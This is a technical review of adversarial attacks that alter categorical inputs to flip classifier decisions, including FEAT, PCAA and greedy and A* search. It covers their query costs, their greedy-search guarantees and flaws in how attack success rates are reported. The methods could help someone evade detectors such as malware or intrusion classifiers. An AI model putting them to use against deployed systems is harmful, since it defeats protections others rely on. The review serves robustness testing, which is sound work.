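SA is exhaustive only at a budget of one, because its first stage tries every possible single change. Xu and colleagues call the second stage a "brutal search", but at a budget of two it tries the combinations of changes on only one pair of features, out of 190 pairs in an IPS record or 1,770 in a Splice record. At a budget of five on Splice, SA makes about 3,400 evaluations, while the budget allows 5.7 billion altered records.

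In the loan example, purpose scores highest, followed by employment and then housing. With a budget of two, SA selects purpose and employment, tries all 16 combinations of their categories, and never changes housing. If employment had scored below housing, SA would have found the pair of changes to purpose and housing that flips the answer. GA would still have missed it, because GA fixes the purpose as "education" before it tests housing. SA's failures at budgets above one therefore aren't evidence that no adversarial example exists.

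GA is a variant of an attack by Yang, Chen and colleagues, published in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018). The original attack ranks features by masking each one with a neutral value, such as the padding that fills up short texts, and observing how the classifier's output changes. This takes one evaluation per feature, so an IPS record would need 20 evaluations instead of about 22,000.

Masking measures how much the current category affects the prediction, but an attack depends on how much a replacement would affect it. In a loan application, the purpose "car" might have no effect while "business" has a large one. Many tables also lack a neutral value to use as a mask; every loan, for example, has a purpose. For their word-based models, Yang and colleagues drew replacements only from the 500 most frequent words, so a failed attack doesn't show whether a rarer word would have succeeded.

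### Forward stepwise greedy search

Forward stepwise greedy search (FSGS) starts with no changes and adds one in each round. It tries every possible change to every feature it has not yet changed, and keeps the one that gives the highest confidence in a wrong class. It needs only the classifier's confidences, so it is a black-box attack.

FSGS is more flexible than plain greedy search, because it can leave earlier changes out again. According to Bao and colleagues, it tests each candidate together with every subset of the changes from previous rounds. After three changes there are eight such subsets. They give the number of evaluations as

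Σ (t from 0 to T) (n − t) · d · 2^t

Here n is the number of features and d the number of categories, which Bao and colleagues write as N and M. T is the number of rounds and t is the number of changes made so far. The factor (n − t) · d counts the candidate changes, and 2^t counts the subsets of earlier changes. For IPS, the first round takes 22,060 evaluations, the second 41,914 and the fifth 282,368, and all five rounds together take 575,766. The formula as written gives 1.1 million for T = 5, because counting from 0 to T adds a sixth round.

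Testing subsets doesn't make the attack on the loan application succeed. In the second round, FSGS can try "lodger" with or without "education", but not with "business", because it has already chosen "education" as the new purpose and the formula doesn't let it switch to another category. FSGS would miss the pair even with a budget of three, while SA would find it because it would select all three features and try all 64 combinations.

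OMPGS speeds up FSGS with gradients. The name comes from orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), a method that builds up a solution by repeatedly adding the component with the largest gradient. OMPGS treats each one-hot indicator as if it could take any value between 0 and 1, and computes how fast the wrong class's confidence would rise with each. It then runs the greedy step on the L candidates with the largest gradients only. The cost becomes

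Σ (t from 0 to T) L · 2^t

With L = 10, two rounds of OMPGS take 30 evaluations, compared with 63,974 for FSGS on IPS. The number of evaluations no longer depends on the number of categories, probably because the gradient ranks feature-category pairs, as in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, which introduced OMPGS. If so, OMPGS never runs the classifier on most of the possible replacements.

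OMPGS recomputes the gradient in every round, so its ranking can reflect changes it has already made. GSA and GGA rank only once, at the original record, so their rankings do not account for one change making another more effective.

### Trying several changes at once

Bao and colleagues call the attack by Lei and colleagues GradAttack, and Xu and colleagues cite it as the source of GSA. The original attack works in rounds. In each round, it computes the gradient for each word's embedding, selects the five words with the largest gradients, and tries every combination of replacements on them, including combinations that leave some words unchanged. It keeps the combination that gives the target class the highest confidence. The search ends when that confidence reaches 0.7 or when the attack has changed a set share of the words, 20% in the main tests. GSA ranks the words only once, so a result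 for GSA may not hold for the original.

Bao and colleagues give the cost of GradAttack as

T · Σ (k from 0 to L) C(L,k) · d^k

Here L is the number of features in a group, and C(L,k) counts the ways of choosing which k of them to change. The sum equals (1 + d)^L, so with at most 15 replacements for each of five words, one round needs up to 16⁵ evaluations, or about a million. Five IPS events with 1,103 values each would need more than 10¹⁵ evaluations. Trying every combination is practical only with short lists of replacements or very small groups.

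An attack that tries combinations can find pairs such as "lodger" and "business" if both features are in the same group. But GradAttack keeps the combination with the highest confidence, even if one with fewer changes would do almost as well. It may use three changes from a tight budget for tiny improvements and have none left for a change that would have flipped the answer. Bao and colleagues note that GradAttack needs many more changes than FSGS or OMPGS.

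Lei and colleagues found that replacing words in groups has another advantage when the classifier's output is random. Their CNN used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units, even when classifying test inputs. The effect of replacing one word could be too small to distinguish from this noise, but the effect of replacing five was clearer. A greedy attack on such a classifier may choose a change that scored well only by chance.

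### FEAT: treating features as slot machines

Bao and colleagues based their own attack, FEAT, on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must decide whether to keep playing the one that has paid best or try the others. FEAT treats each feature as a machine and each change to that feature as a play.

The reward for a change is the highest confidence in any wrong class, minus the confidence in the correct class, plus 1 to avoid negative values. The paper's appendix takes both confidences from the altered record, so a reward above 1 means that the answer has flipped. The main text takes the correct class's confidence from the original record, so the answer can flip even when the reward is below 1.

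FEAT chooses features by an upper-confidence score, which favours features that have done well or that the attack has rarely tried:

B = μ + √(α · δ² · log t / t_l) + log t / t_l

For a given feature, μ is the average reward so far and δ² its variance. Here t is the total number of tries, and t_l is the number on this feature. The parameter α sets how much weight uncertain rewards receive.

Suppose α is 2 and the attack has made four tries. Three were on feature A, with an average reward of 0.60 and a variance of 0.01. One was on feature B, with a reward of 0.50. Feature A scores 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.46 = 1.16. Feature B scores 0.50 + 0 + 1.39 = 1.89, so FEAT tries B next even though its reward was lower.

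The full attack, FEAT, combines this score with gradients. It ranks all features by gradient and changes each of the top L once to obtain a first reward. For the next τ rounds, it picks the feature with the highest score, changes it and adds it to the list of changed features. Then it ranks all features again. The search ends when the list reaches the budget or the search reaches the time limit, which was 1,000 seconds in the main tests.

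Some details of the procedure are unclear, and they affect what the attack can find. Bao and colleagues set τ to a third of the budget in one place but report elsewhere that 5 and 6 worked best. With a budget of five, τ = 5 would mean that FEAT ranks the features by gradient only once. Their pseudocode also checks the length of the list only before each new ranking. With τ = 2 and a budget of five, the list could grow from four features to six, unless the code has another check.

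The paper proves a limit on FEAT's regret, a standard measure in bandit problems. Regret is the reward an attack loses by not always choosing the feature with the best average reward. If Δ_l is the difference between the best average and that of feature l, the expected regret after T rounds is at most

Σ (l from 1 to L) [8(δ_l²/Δ_l + 2) log T + α/(α − 2) · Δ_l]

The regret therefore grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The last term makes sense only if α is greater than 2, although Bao and colleagues also tested FEAT with α set to 0 and 2.

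The proof also assumes that the distribution of a feature's rewards stays the same throughout, but each change to the record can alter the effect of the next one. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this. They don't prove that the assumption holds, but they found that over a few consecutive rounds, the rewards of the ten most sensitive features had a standard deviation below 1% of their average.

Even if both conditions hold, low regret doesn't mean that the attack finds an adversarial example. Regret compares the attack with the best single feature, which in the loan example is purpose. An attack that changed the purpose in every round would have zero regret but would never flip the answer. The evidence that FEAT works therefore has to come from experiments, and the bound adds little to it.

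Bao and colleagues also built a black-box version, FEAT-B, which picks the L features at random instead of by gradient. It needs about L · d + T evaluations. With 20 features a random selection has a fair chance of including the important ones, but with 5,000 it can easily miss them.

### PCAA: searching over probabilities

The probabilistic categorical adversarial attack (PCAA) of Xu and colleagues gives each feature a probability for every category, so drawing one category per feature produces a complete record. Instead of searching directly for one altered record, the attack adjusts these probabilities until the records it draws have a high loss and few changes. Gradient methods become usable again because probabilities can change in small steps.

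With π for all the probabilities together, the goal is to

maximise the expected loss of f(x′), with x′ drawn from π, subject to Pr(more than ε changes) ≤ δ

Here δ is the share of draws that may exceed the budget. Neither part of this problem has a directly computable gradient, because drawing a category and counting changes both involve jumps. PCAA replaces each with a smooth approximation.

**The draw.** The Gumbel-softmax method adds random noise g_j to the logarithm of each category's probability and turns the results into weights:

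x′_ij = exp((log π_ij + g_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp((log π_ik + g_k)/τ)

In this formula, τ is a temperature, not FEAT's number of rounds. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so the category with the largest sum of noise and log-probability is an exact random draw from π.

Suppose the loan's purpose has probabilities of 0.7 for "car" and 0.1 for each of "education", "repairs" and "business", and the noise is 0.2, 1.5, −0.3 and 2.4. "Business" has the largest sum of log-probability and noise. At a temperature of 1, the four weights are about 0.34, 0.18, 0.03 and 0.44. At 0.1 they are about 0.07, 0, 0 and 0.93, which is close to a one-hot vector. The weights change smoothly with the probabilities, so the attack can compute a gradient. It averages the gradient over several draws of the noise before each step.

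**The number of changes.** PCAA replaces the limit on changes with a penalty. If p_i is the probability that feature i keeps its original category, the penalty starts when Σ −log p_i exceeds a threshold ζ. The attack then maximises

expected loss − λ · max(Σ −log p_i − ζ, 0)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Xu and colleagues treat the sum as an approximation of the number of changed features. The expected number is actually Σ (1 − p_i). The two nearly agree when each p_i is close to 1, but differ greatly for a feature that the attack is almost certain to change. One feature with a 99% chance of changing contributes 0.99 to the expected number and 4.6 to the sum. Twenty features with a 5% chance each contribute 1.0 to both.

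The penalty therefore favours many unlikely changes over one decisive change, even though an attack needs the latter. It also allows individual draws to exceed the budget. If each of twenty features has a 5% chance of changing, about a quarter of the draws contain two or more changes.

Xu and colleagues deal with this by trying several thresholds. For each threshold ζ, they optimise the probabilities, draw 100 records, and count a success if any record flips the answer within the budget. Because they check each success on an actual record, it is as valid as one from any other attack, but a failure depends on which thresholds they try and how many records they draw.

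The probabilities allow PCAA to find some pairs that greedy search misses. Let p be the probability of "lodger" and q the probability of "business", with everything else unchanged. To keep the arithmetic simple, use the confidence in "will default" instead of the loss. Its expected value is

0.20 + 0.02p − 0.02q + 0.50pq

Once p is above 0.04, raising q raises the expected confidence, so the attack can find that "business" is useful in combination, although it is harmful alone. But "education" is another possible value of the same feature, and until p reaches 0.34, moving probability from "car" to "education" helps more than moving it to "business". An attack that starts close to the original record may therefore settle on "education". Whether it finds the pair can depend on the starting point, the noise and the step size.

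The final draws may not help much in such a case. Xu and colleagues plotted the optimised probabilities for several IPS features and found that, for each feature, one category was far more likely than the rest. They see this as an advantage because a few draws are enough. But if the most likely record fails, most of the 100 draws will be that same record or one that differs only slightly.

A related difficulty arises when an attack optimises probabilities but is judged on actual records. *MUGEN* (2026), which alters graph data so that models cannot learn from it, notes that a step can improve the probabilities without improving the record drawn from them once the budget is enforced. Its method evaluates valid changes to categorical features directly, without using probabilities.

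Yang and colleagues had earlier used the Gumbel method for a different purpose in their Gumbel Attack, which trains a network to choose which features of any record to change and what to replace them with. Once trained, the network can attack many records with little computation. PCAA starts from scratch on each record, which takes longer but lets it adapt to that record.

### What the searches cost

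The table writes both papers' formulas in one notation. The numbers are for one IPS record, with 20 features and 1,103 categories, and a budget of two changes. The assumptions are groups of two features (L = 2), two inner rounds for FEAT, and as many rounds as two changes require.

| Attack | How it selects features | Evaluations per record | IPS, two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | loss, once | nd + d^ε | 1,238,669 |
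| GA | loss, once | nd + εd | 24,266 |
| GSA | gradient, once | 1 + d^ε | 1,216,610 |
| GGA | gradient, once | 1 + εd | 2,207 |
| FSGS | best gain, every round | Σ (n − t) · d · 2^t | 63,974 |
| OMPGS | gradient, then best gain | Σ L · 2^t | 6 |
| GradAttack | gradient, every round | T · Σ C(L,k) · d^k | 1,218,816 |
| FEAT | gradient, then upper-confidence score | (L · d + τ) · T | 2,208 |
| PCAA | probabilities | constant C₁ | same at every budget |

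Xu and colleagues' formulas give only the order of growth and count a gradient computation as one evaluation. PCAA's constant C₁ is the number of gradient steps times the number of draws per step, and the attack repeats all of these for each threshold it tries. C₁ alone can exceed the total number of evaluations a simpler attack needs. On Splice, GA took less than one second per record and PCAA took about three.

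The running times on IPS mostly follow the formulas. GA took 35 seconds at a budget of one and 43 at five, while PCAA took between 12 and 15 seconds at every budget. SA's time rose from 38.5 seconds at a budget of one to 2,028 at two, and Xu and colleagues report more than ten hours at three, where the formula gives 1.3 billion evaluations. The exception is at a budget of two, where SA and GSA should need almost the same number of evaluations, but GSA took only half as long.

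Bao and colleagues' evaluation counts fit their formulas less well. FSGS averaged 37,000 evaluations on IPS at a budget of five, which is between the number needed for one round and for two. This is plausible if many records needed only one change. FEAT averaged 111, but its formula multiplies the number of selected features by the number of categories, which gives at least 1,103 for a single feature. On EHR, FEAT averaged 20 evaluations, although each visit has 4,130 possible codes.

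GradAttack shows a similar gap. It used 2,100 evaluations on IPS, but trying even groups of two would need 1.2 million per round. These attacks probably used gradients to narrow down the categories too, or tried only a short list. Either way, they searched far fewer records than the formulas imply, so a failed attack rules out fewer possible changes.

All the attacks in the table need the classifier's confidences or gradients. Other attacks, which Dyrmishi and colleagues call decision-based, use only the predicted class. If a greedy attack gets only labels, all nine single changes to the loan application produce "will repay", so it has no basis for ranking them. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) presents a decision-based attack for tables that mix numbers and categories. It alters a record, using only valid values, until the label changes. Hiding the confidences can therefore stop FEAT or PCAA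 without making the classifier more robust.

### When greedy search comes close to the best attack

Greedy search has a guarantee if changes have diminishing returns. Let g(S) be the highest confidence in the wrong class that an attack can reach by using any of the changes in a set S. The function g is submodular if, for every set X contained in a larger set Y, and every change c outside Y,

g(X ∪ {c}) − g(X) ≥ g(Y ∪ {c}) − g(Y)

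When a change never adds more to a large set of changes than to a smaller set inside it, a classic theorem guarantees that greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain within the budget.

This guarantee applies to confidence, so the answer may still not flip. Suppose the best attack would raise the confidence in "will default" from 0.20 to 0.65, a gain of 0.45. Greedy search is guaranteed to gain only 0.28, which would bring the confidence to 0.48. If it gains no more than that, the answer stays the same and the tester records a failed attack, even though an adversarial example exists.

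The loan classifier in the example is not submodular. Adding "business" to an empty set gains nothing, because the attack can leave it unused, but adding it to a set that contains "lodger" raises the confidence from 0.22 to 0.70.

Lei and colleagues proved that two kinds of neural network are submodular under strict conditions. The first is a CNN whose filters never overlap, with no softmax or dropout layer and no negative weights in its output layer. The attack may also use only replacements that don't lower any filter's response. The second is a recurrent network (the family that includes LSTMs) whose memory is a single number. Its weights must be positive and its activation function concave, so that the function's output rises more and more slowly as its input grows.

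Classifiers used in practice rarely look like this. The LSTM that Lei and colleagues attacked had 512 memory units. Bao and colleagues used ReLU, an activation function that is not concave. A network without negative output weights also could not treat any pattern as evidence against a class.

A weaker version of the property covers more classifiers. Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues (2016), in *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity*, studied how to choose a few variables for a statistical model, which is a similar search problem. They use the submodularity ratio γ, the smallest value, over sets A and B with no element in common, of

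(sum of the gains from adding each element of B to A separately) / (gain from adding all of B to A together)

The ratio is at least 1 for a submodular function. In the loan example, when A is empty and B contains "lodger" and "business", the separate gains are 0.02 and 0, while the joint gain is 0.50, so the ratio is at most 0.04.

Elenberg and colleagues proved the minimum share of the largest gain that each of three search methods achieves. Forward stepwise search, which FSGS corresponds to, achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ). Ranking all candidates once and taking the best k achieves at least γ/k. Choosing by gradient in every round, as OMPGS does, achieves at least 1 − e^(−m/M), where m and M are the smallest and largest curvature of the function. If γ and m/M are both 0.5 and k is five, the guarantees are 39% for the two stepwise methods and 10% for the single ranking. If γ is 0.04, the guarantee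 for forward stepwise search is only 4%.

Those proofs require a concave function, which has a single peak, and most neural networks are not concave. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* extends the result to other functions, but the guarantee can become tiny. When m is zero or negative, its lower bound for γ is

1 / (2M · (1 + k²|m| / (2‖∇f‖²)))

where ‖∇f‖ is the size of the gradient over the features that the attack changes. With M = 10, m = −10, a gradient of size 1 and five changes, the bound is about 0.0004. Greedy search is then certain of only 0.04% of the best gain. It may do much better in practice, but the theorem can't tell a tester whether it did.

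Bao and colleagues go further, arguing that attacking any classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change, is a weakly submodular problem. Most deployed networks have such a constant. But a classifier can meet this condition even if some changes work only together. Suppose its confidence in the wrong class is 0.2 + 0.5ab, where a and b equal 1 if the attack makes the first and second change and 0 otherwise. This function is smooth, but each change alone gains nothing and both together gain 0.5, so γ is zero and the guarantee is lost. The gradient at the original record is also zero, so it would give OMPGS and FEAT no basis for selecting either feature.

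Bao and colleagues point out that gains need not diminish for a general classifier. A tester would need γ to know how good greedy search is on a particular classifier, but computing γ exactly requires finding the best attack on many sets of changes, which greedy search was meant to avoid.

### Searches that can turn back

Greedy search misses the loan pair because it never revisits "education". One remedy is to allow swaps. The search in *MUGEN* can undo an earlier change and make another in the same step, or switch a feature it has already changed to a different category. On the loan application, such a search could replace "self-employed" with "lodger" and then "education" with "business", but only if it accepted a temporary drop from 0.45 to 0.37, which a search limited to improvements would not do.

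*Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) treats the altered records as points in a network and links two records if one permitted change turns one into the other. Most earlier attacks follow a single path through this network, always taking the step that looks best. The paper instead uses A*, a standard method for finding shortest routes. A* keeps a list of unfinished paths and always continues the one with the lowest total of the cost so far and the estimated cost still needed to flip the answer. A path that began with "lodger" stays on the list even though "education" looked better at first.

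If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first adversarial example A* finds has the lowest possible cost. When every change costs the same, this gives the exact minimum number of changes needed to flip the answer, which no other attack here can provide. The paper bases its estimates on how far a record is from a different answer when features may take any numerical value. This distance is easy to compute for a linear classifier but hard for most neural networks. Without a useful estimate, A* has to examine nearly all lower-cost records before it finds one that flips the answer, which on IPS can again take hundreds of millions of evaluations.

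## Comparing attack success rates across methods

Testers have no guarantee of which search will find the most adversarial examples on an ordinary neural network, so researchers run several attacks on the same classifier and compare their success rates. Most of the evidence for categorical data comes from two papers. Bao and colleagues compared FEAT with six other attacks on four datasets, and Xu and colleagues compared PCAA with four others on three. Each team concluded that its own attack offered the best mix of success and speed.

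### FEAT against six other attacks

Bao and colleagues compared FEAT with FSGS, OMPGS, GradAttack and FEAT-B, the variant that picks features at random instead of by gradient. On Yelp-5, they also ran two attacks designed for text. TextFooler ranks words by importance and replaces them with words that have similar embeddings, while TextBugger relies on typing errors. On each dataset, all attacks had the same budget and a limit of 1,000 seconds per record. Each table cell gives the success rate, average number of queries and average time.

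| Attack | Yelp-5, 6 changes | IPS, 5 changes | PEDec, 14 changes | EHR, 6 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEAT | 97%; 887; 0.14 s | 92%; 111; 0.28 s | 91%; 5,923; 2.89 s | 94%; 20; 0.35 s |
| FEAT-B | 90%; 2,057; 0.14 s | 74%; 2,500; 19.5 s | 87%; 9,959; 3.65 s | 94%; 7,108; 167 s |
| FSGS | 97%; 24,000; 0.52 s | 80%; 37,000; 136 s | 88%; 213,256; 435 s | 84%; 58,000; 482 s |
| OMPGS | 96%; 7,000; 1.25 s | 77%; 127; 1.99 s | 80%; 27,758; 360 s | 94%; 35; 27.5 s |
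| GradAttack | 78%; 10,000; 0.15 s | 59%; 2,100; 21.2 s | 67%; 18,563; 3.51 s | 94%; 204; 2.34 s |
| TextFooler | 88%; 167; 0.42 s | – | – | – |
| TextBugger | 64%; 23; 1.18 s | – | – | – |

FEAT was the fastest attack or tied for fastest on every dataset, but it succeeded much more often than all the others only on IPS. On Yelp-5, its success rate tied with that of FSGS, which needed 27 times as many queries. On EHR, four attacks reached a 94% success rate, so the choice between them depends on how much time and how many queries they need.

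On IPS, FEAT combined gradient ranking with bandit search and succeeded on 92% of records. FEAT-B, which uses the bandit search without the ranking, reached 74%, and OMPGS, which uses the ranking with a greedy search, reached 77%. On EHR, the combination did not increase the success rate. Dyrmishi and colleagues found limited evidence that combined attacks consistently beat strong single ones.

The comparison with TextFooler and TextBugger is weaker evidence about the search method, because the attacks probably weren't allowed to make the same changes. TextFooler can use only words similar to the original, and any search succeeds more easily with a wider choice of words. Bao and colleagues attribute FEAT's higher success to the fact that it evaluates every candidate word at the start. Separating the two explanations would have required giving FEAT the same word lists as TextFooler.

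### PCAA against four two-stage attacks

Xu and colleagues ran PCAA alongside SA and GA, which select features by loss, and GSA and GGA, which select them by gradient. The table gives success rates as percentages for budgets of one to five changes, and the average time at a budget of two. A dash means the attack would have taken more than ten hours.

| Dataset | Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Seconds, 2 changes |
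|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | SA | 66.1 | 81.2 | – | – | – | 2,028 |
| | GA | 66.1 | 71.3 | 79.4 | 85.3 | 91.2 | 38.1 |
| | GSA | 41.5 | 75.5 | – | – | – | 1,022 |
| | GGA | 41.5 | 63.7 | 70.8 | 75.9 | 82.4 | 2.0 |
| | PCAA | 67.6 | 80.5 | 88.4 | 93.7 | 96.6 | 13.8 |
| AG's News | SA | 41.2 | 67.4 | 75.9 | 83.1 | – | 21.9 |
| | GA | 41.2 | 60.7 | 66.3 | 74.5 | 86.6 | 15.4 |
| | GSA | 32.4 | 59.2 | 67.8 | 79.2 | – | 3.2 |
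| | GGA | 32.4 | 41.3 | 56.1 | 67.5 | 72.3 | 0.4 |
| | PCAA | 46.3 | 67.3 | 76.7 | 84.7 | 90.2 | 15.8 |
| Splice | SA | 72.1 | 79.0 | 86.6 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 1.0 |
| | GA | 72.1 | 74.4 | 78.2 | 80.6 | 83.7 | 0.9 |
| | GSA | 61.7 | 68.3 | 72.8 | 77.1 | 82.5 | 0.08 |
| | GGA | 61.7 | 65.3 | 70.3 | 74.8 | 80.5 | 0.03 |
| | PCAA | 72.1 | 79.3 | 86.1 | 90.3 | 92.9 | 2.8 |

PCAA's attack success rate was about 7 percentage points higher than GA's and 17 higher than GGA's, averaged over the three datasets and five budgets. Xu and colleagues write that PCAA beat these two methods by "over 12%". In percentage points, its lead over GGA is that large in most cases, but its lead over GA never exceeds 10.4.

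PCAA's advantage over SA is mostly speed. On Splice, their success rates are within half a percentage point of each other at every budget. On AG's News with four changes, SA took 19,160 seconds (more than five hours), while PCAA took 18 seconds and had a slightly higher success rate. The speed advantage disappears when there are few categories to choose from. On Splice with three changes, SA took 1.4 seconds and PCAA took 3.2. PCAA also has a higher success rate than SA on AG's News with a single change. SA tries every permitted change in that case, so PCAA should not be able to beat it, which raises doubts about whether the two attacks were scored in the same way.

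### Which inputs count

Papers define attack success rate with different numerators and denominators. Let c be accuracy on clean inputs and a be accuracy after the attack. *LimeAttack* (2023), an attack on text classifiers, divides the number of wrong answers after the attack by the number of all inputs, which gives 1 − a. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) attacks only correctly classified inputs so that clean accuracy does not distort the result, which gives (c − a)/c. *TextDecepter* (2020) uses the drop in accuracy, c − a.

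The Yelp-5 classifier, with a clean accuracy of 61%, shows how far apart these are:

| Definition | Formula | Attack that changes nothing | Attack that flips half of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among all inputs | 1 − a | 39% | 69.5% |
| Flipped answers among correctly classified inputs | (c − a)/c | 0% | 50% |
| Fall in accuracy | c − a | 0% | 30.5% |

The formulas assume that the attack never turns a wrong answer into a correct one. The second formula is the most useful for comparing classifiers, because it gives 0% for an attack that does nothing and 100% for one that makes every correct answer wrong. Orsini and colleagues report this quantity as the percentage fall in accuracy. One of their fake news detectors fell from 84% accuracy to 43%, which they record as a 49% drop.

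Adversarial accuracy can also cause confusion. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023), which proposes a defence for text classifiers, defines it as 100% minus the success rate. This works only if inputs that were misclassified before the attack count as successes. In the last column of the table, a tester who counted only initially correct inputs would report a success rate of 50% and therefore an adversarial accuracy of 50%, although the classifier gets only 30.5% of reviews right under attack.

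Bao and colleagues report a 97% success rate for FEAT on Yelp-5, which cannot be a fall in accuracy because clean accuracy is only 61%. If their rates include reviews that the classifier already got wrong, FEAT flipped 95% of the correct answers and TextBugger flipped 41%, a lead of 54 points instead of the published 33. On IPS, where clean accuracy is 92%, the same conversion changes FEAT's rate by less than a point. All three formulas rank attacks on the same classifier and inputs in the same order, so not knowing which one Bao and colleagues used does not affect which attack comes first within a column.

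Counting inputs that were misclassified before the attack as successes affects comparisons of different classifiers. In the tables for their defence tests, Xu and colleagues report error rates as "SR" (success rate). An LSTM that they trained on film reviews with their own defence had an error rate of 18.6% before any attack and 33.9% under PCAA. PCAA therefore flipped 18.8% of the correct answers, little more than half the reported 33.9%.

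Their main results probably also count inputs that were misclassified before the attack. For the undefended AG's News classifier, the defence table gives error rates of 83.09% under SA, 79.28% under GSA, 74.43% under GA and 67.53% under GGA. The success rates for four changes in the main table are nearly identical, at 83.10%, 79.22%, 74.47% and 67.53%. If these are the same measurements, the "successes" include the 8.7% of articles that the classifier got wrong before the attack. This would inflate the success rates of weak attacks the most. For example, GGA's 32.4% with one change would mean that it flipped only 26% of the correct answers.

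Attack success rates also depend on which inputs are attacked. *GenFighter* (2024), a defence for text classifiers, measures clean accuracy on the whole test set but runs attacks on 1,000 random texts, so its clean accuracy and accuracy under attack differ partly by chance. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) warns that such sampling may introduce selection bias and instead attacks every correctly classified text, but only within lengths of 10 to 100, to save time. This limit could make the average input easier or harder to attack, whereas a random sample of 1,000 adds some noise but does not favour any kind of text.

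The number of records attacked is unclear in both main comparisons. A fifth of the IPS data is about 48,500 records. At 136 seconds each, FSGS alone would have needed 76 days to attack them one after another. SA would have needed 22 days to attack just 100 AG's News articles with four changes. The teams may have run many attacks at once or used much smaller samples than the dataset sizes suggest.

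### Time, queries and repeated attempts

Two attacks with the same limit on changes can differ greatly in how many changes they have time to make. On PEDec, FSGS made about 490 queries a second, or 490,000 in 1,000 seconds. By Bao and colleagues' formula, five rounds of FSGS on 5,000 signatures take about 310,000 queries and six take 630,000, so FSGS would have run out of time during the sixth round. Because it adds one change per round, it would have made only five of the 14 permitted changes. Making all 14 would have taken about 160 million queries, or almost four days for a single program.

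If the formula describes the code correctly, FSGS had time for about five changes per program when it reached 88% on PEDec, while FEAT could make up to 14 when it reached 91%. The comparison is fair for a tester who has 1,000 seconds per program, but it does not show that FEAT would find more adversarial examples if both attacks could finish. A faster computer would give FSGS more rounds and perhaps a higher success rate, even with the same classifier and budget.

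Average query counts can also mislead when they leave out failed attacks, as Bao and colleagues' average does. Suppose that one attack flips the 50 easiest of 100 records with 10 queries each and stops after 1,000 queries on each of the others. Its average is 10. A second attack flips the same 50 with 10 queries each and the other 50 with 500 each. Its average is 255, although it never uses more queries than the first attack on any record. TextBugger's average of 23 queries on Yelp-5 covers only the 64% of reviews on which it succeeded.

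Query counts also omit part of the work of gradient-based attacks. On the IPS dataset, FEAT and OMPGS needed similar numbers of queries (111 and 127), but OMPGS took seven times as long because, according to Bao and colleagues, it computes gradients much more often. Running time includes this work but depends on the computer and on how many records the code can process together, so a useful comparison reports both query counts and running time.

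PCAA had more chances to succeed than the other attacks, because Xu and colleagues counted it as successful if any of the 100 records drawn at each penalty threshold changed the model's prediction. As they describe SA and GA, each returns only the record with the highest loss, which may not change the prediction even if another record tried during the search did. Counting SA or GA as successful if any record it tried changed the prediction would have treated all the attacks alike.

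On the undefended AG's News classifier, PCAA's success rate is 84.7% in the main table for four changes but 80.8% in the defence table, where it falls behind SA. The four rivals have almost the same figures in both tables. The paper does not explain the difference. The team may have used fewer thresholds or fewer draws in the defence tests, in which case the extra attempts added about four points to PCAA's success rate.

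Differences in tuning can also affect the comparison. Bao and colleagues tried four values of FEAT's exploration parameter α. On IPS with five changes, FEAT succeeded on 81% of records with α at 0, and on 92% or 93% with α at 2, 4 or 8, so its lead there doesn't depend on a precise choice. On EHR with six changes, the same four values gave 84%, 90%, 90% and 93.5%, and only the last puts FEAT level with the three rivals at 94%. If the rivals were not tuned similarly, the table compares FEAT at its best with methods that might have done better with more tuning.

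A tester can avoid some of the problems in comparing attacks by setting the same query limit for each and reporting how many inputs each attack gets the classifier to label differently within that limit. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* notes that a lower limit makes a classifier look more robust. In 2023, it found no established protocol for testing text classifiers. Its own tests set no limit on queries, which is the hardest condition for a defence.

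### Gradients, confidences or labels only

The attacks in both comparisons also had different access to the classifier. FSGS and FEAT-B use only confidences, while FEAT, OMPGS and GradAttack also use gradients, so FEAT's lead over FSGS on IPS reflects both a different search method and more information. FEAT leads by 15 points among the attacks that use gradients. FSGS beats FEAT-B by 6 points but uses 15 times as many queries. For a company that exposes only confidences, the relevant comparison is between FSGS and FEAT-B, because FEAT's 92% depends on access to gradients.

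Xu and colleagues' table needs the same care because the methods require different access to the model. PCAA needs gradients, while SA and GA need only the loss, which an attacker can calculate from the model's confidences and the correct class. An attacker without access to the model's internals can't use PCAA, so they gain nothing when it beats GA by a few points.

If an attacker sees only the predicted label, none of these methods works as described. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, compared five attacks on text for this case. All five replace random words with synonyms until the label changes, then try to make the altered text more like the original while keeping the wrong label. Four use greedy search. The new attack, LBA, repeatedly picks a replaced word at random and proposes another synonym. It estimates whether the proposal is worth a query from the similarity of the texts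 and from which positions have flipped the label before.

Guo and colleagues gave each attack three query limits per dataset and counted the queries spent on the random start. For short film reviews of about 20 words, the limits were 50, 100 and 150. For IMDB reviews of about 215 words, they were 400, 700 and 1,000. They also ran TextFooler and TextBugger, with access to confidences, under the same limits. These are the results against BERT, a pretrained language model, at the lowest limit:

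| Attack | Sees | Short reviews, 50 queries: success | Words changed | IMDB, 400 queries: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBA | label | 90.7% | 14.0% | 87.3% | 4.2% |
| HLA | label | 90.7% | 31.0% | 87.3% | 22.9% |
| TextFooler | confidences | 13.7% | 11.4% | 40.3% | 3.1% |
| TextBugger | confidences | 32.6% | 10.2% | 44.8% | 4.7% |

LBA and HLA, an older attack based on a genetic algorithm, have identical success rates because they share the random start. Once the label has flipped, the attack has succeeded, and the rest of the search affects only the quality of the text. Label-only attacks in this setting can therefore be ranked by the number of words they change, but not by success rate. On an average IMDB review, LBA changed about 9 words and HLA about 49.

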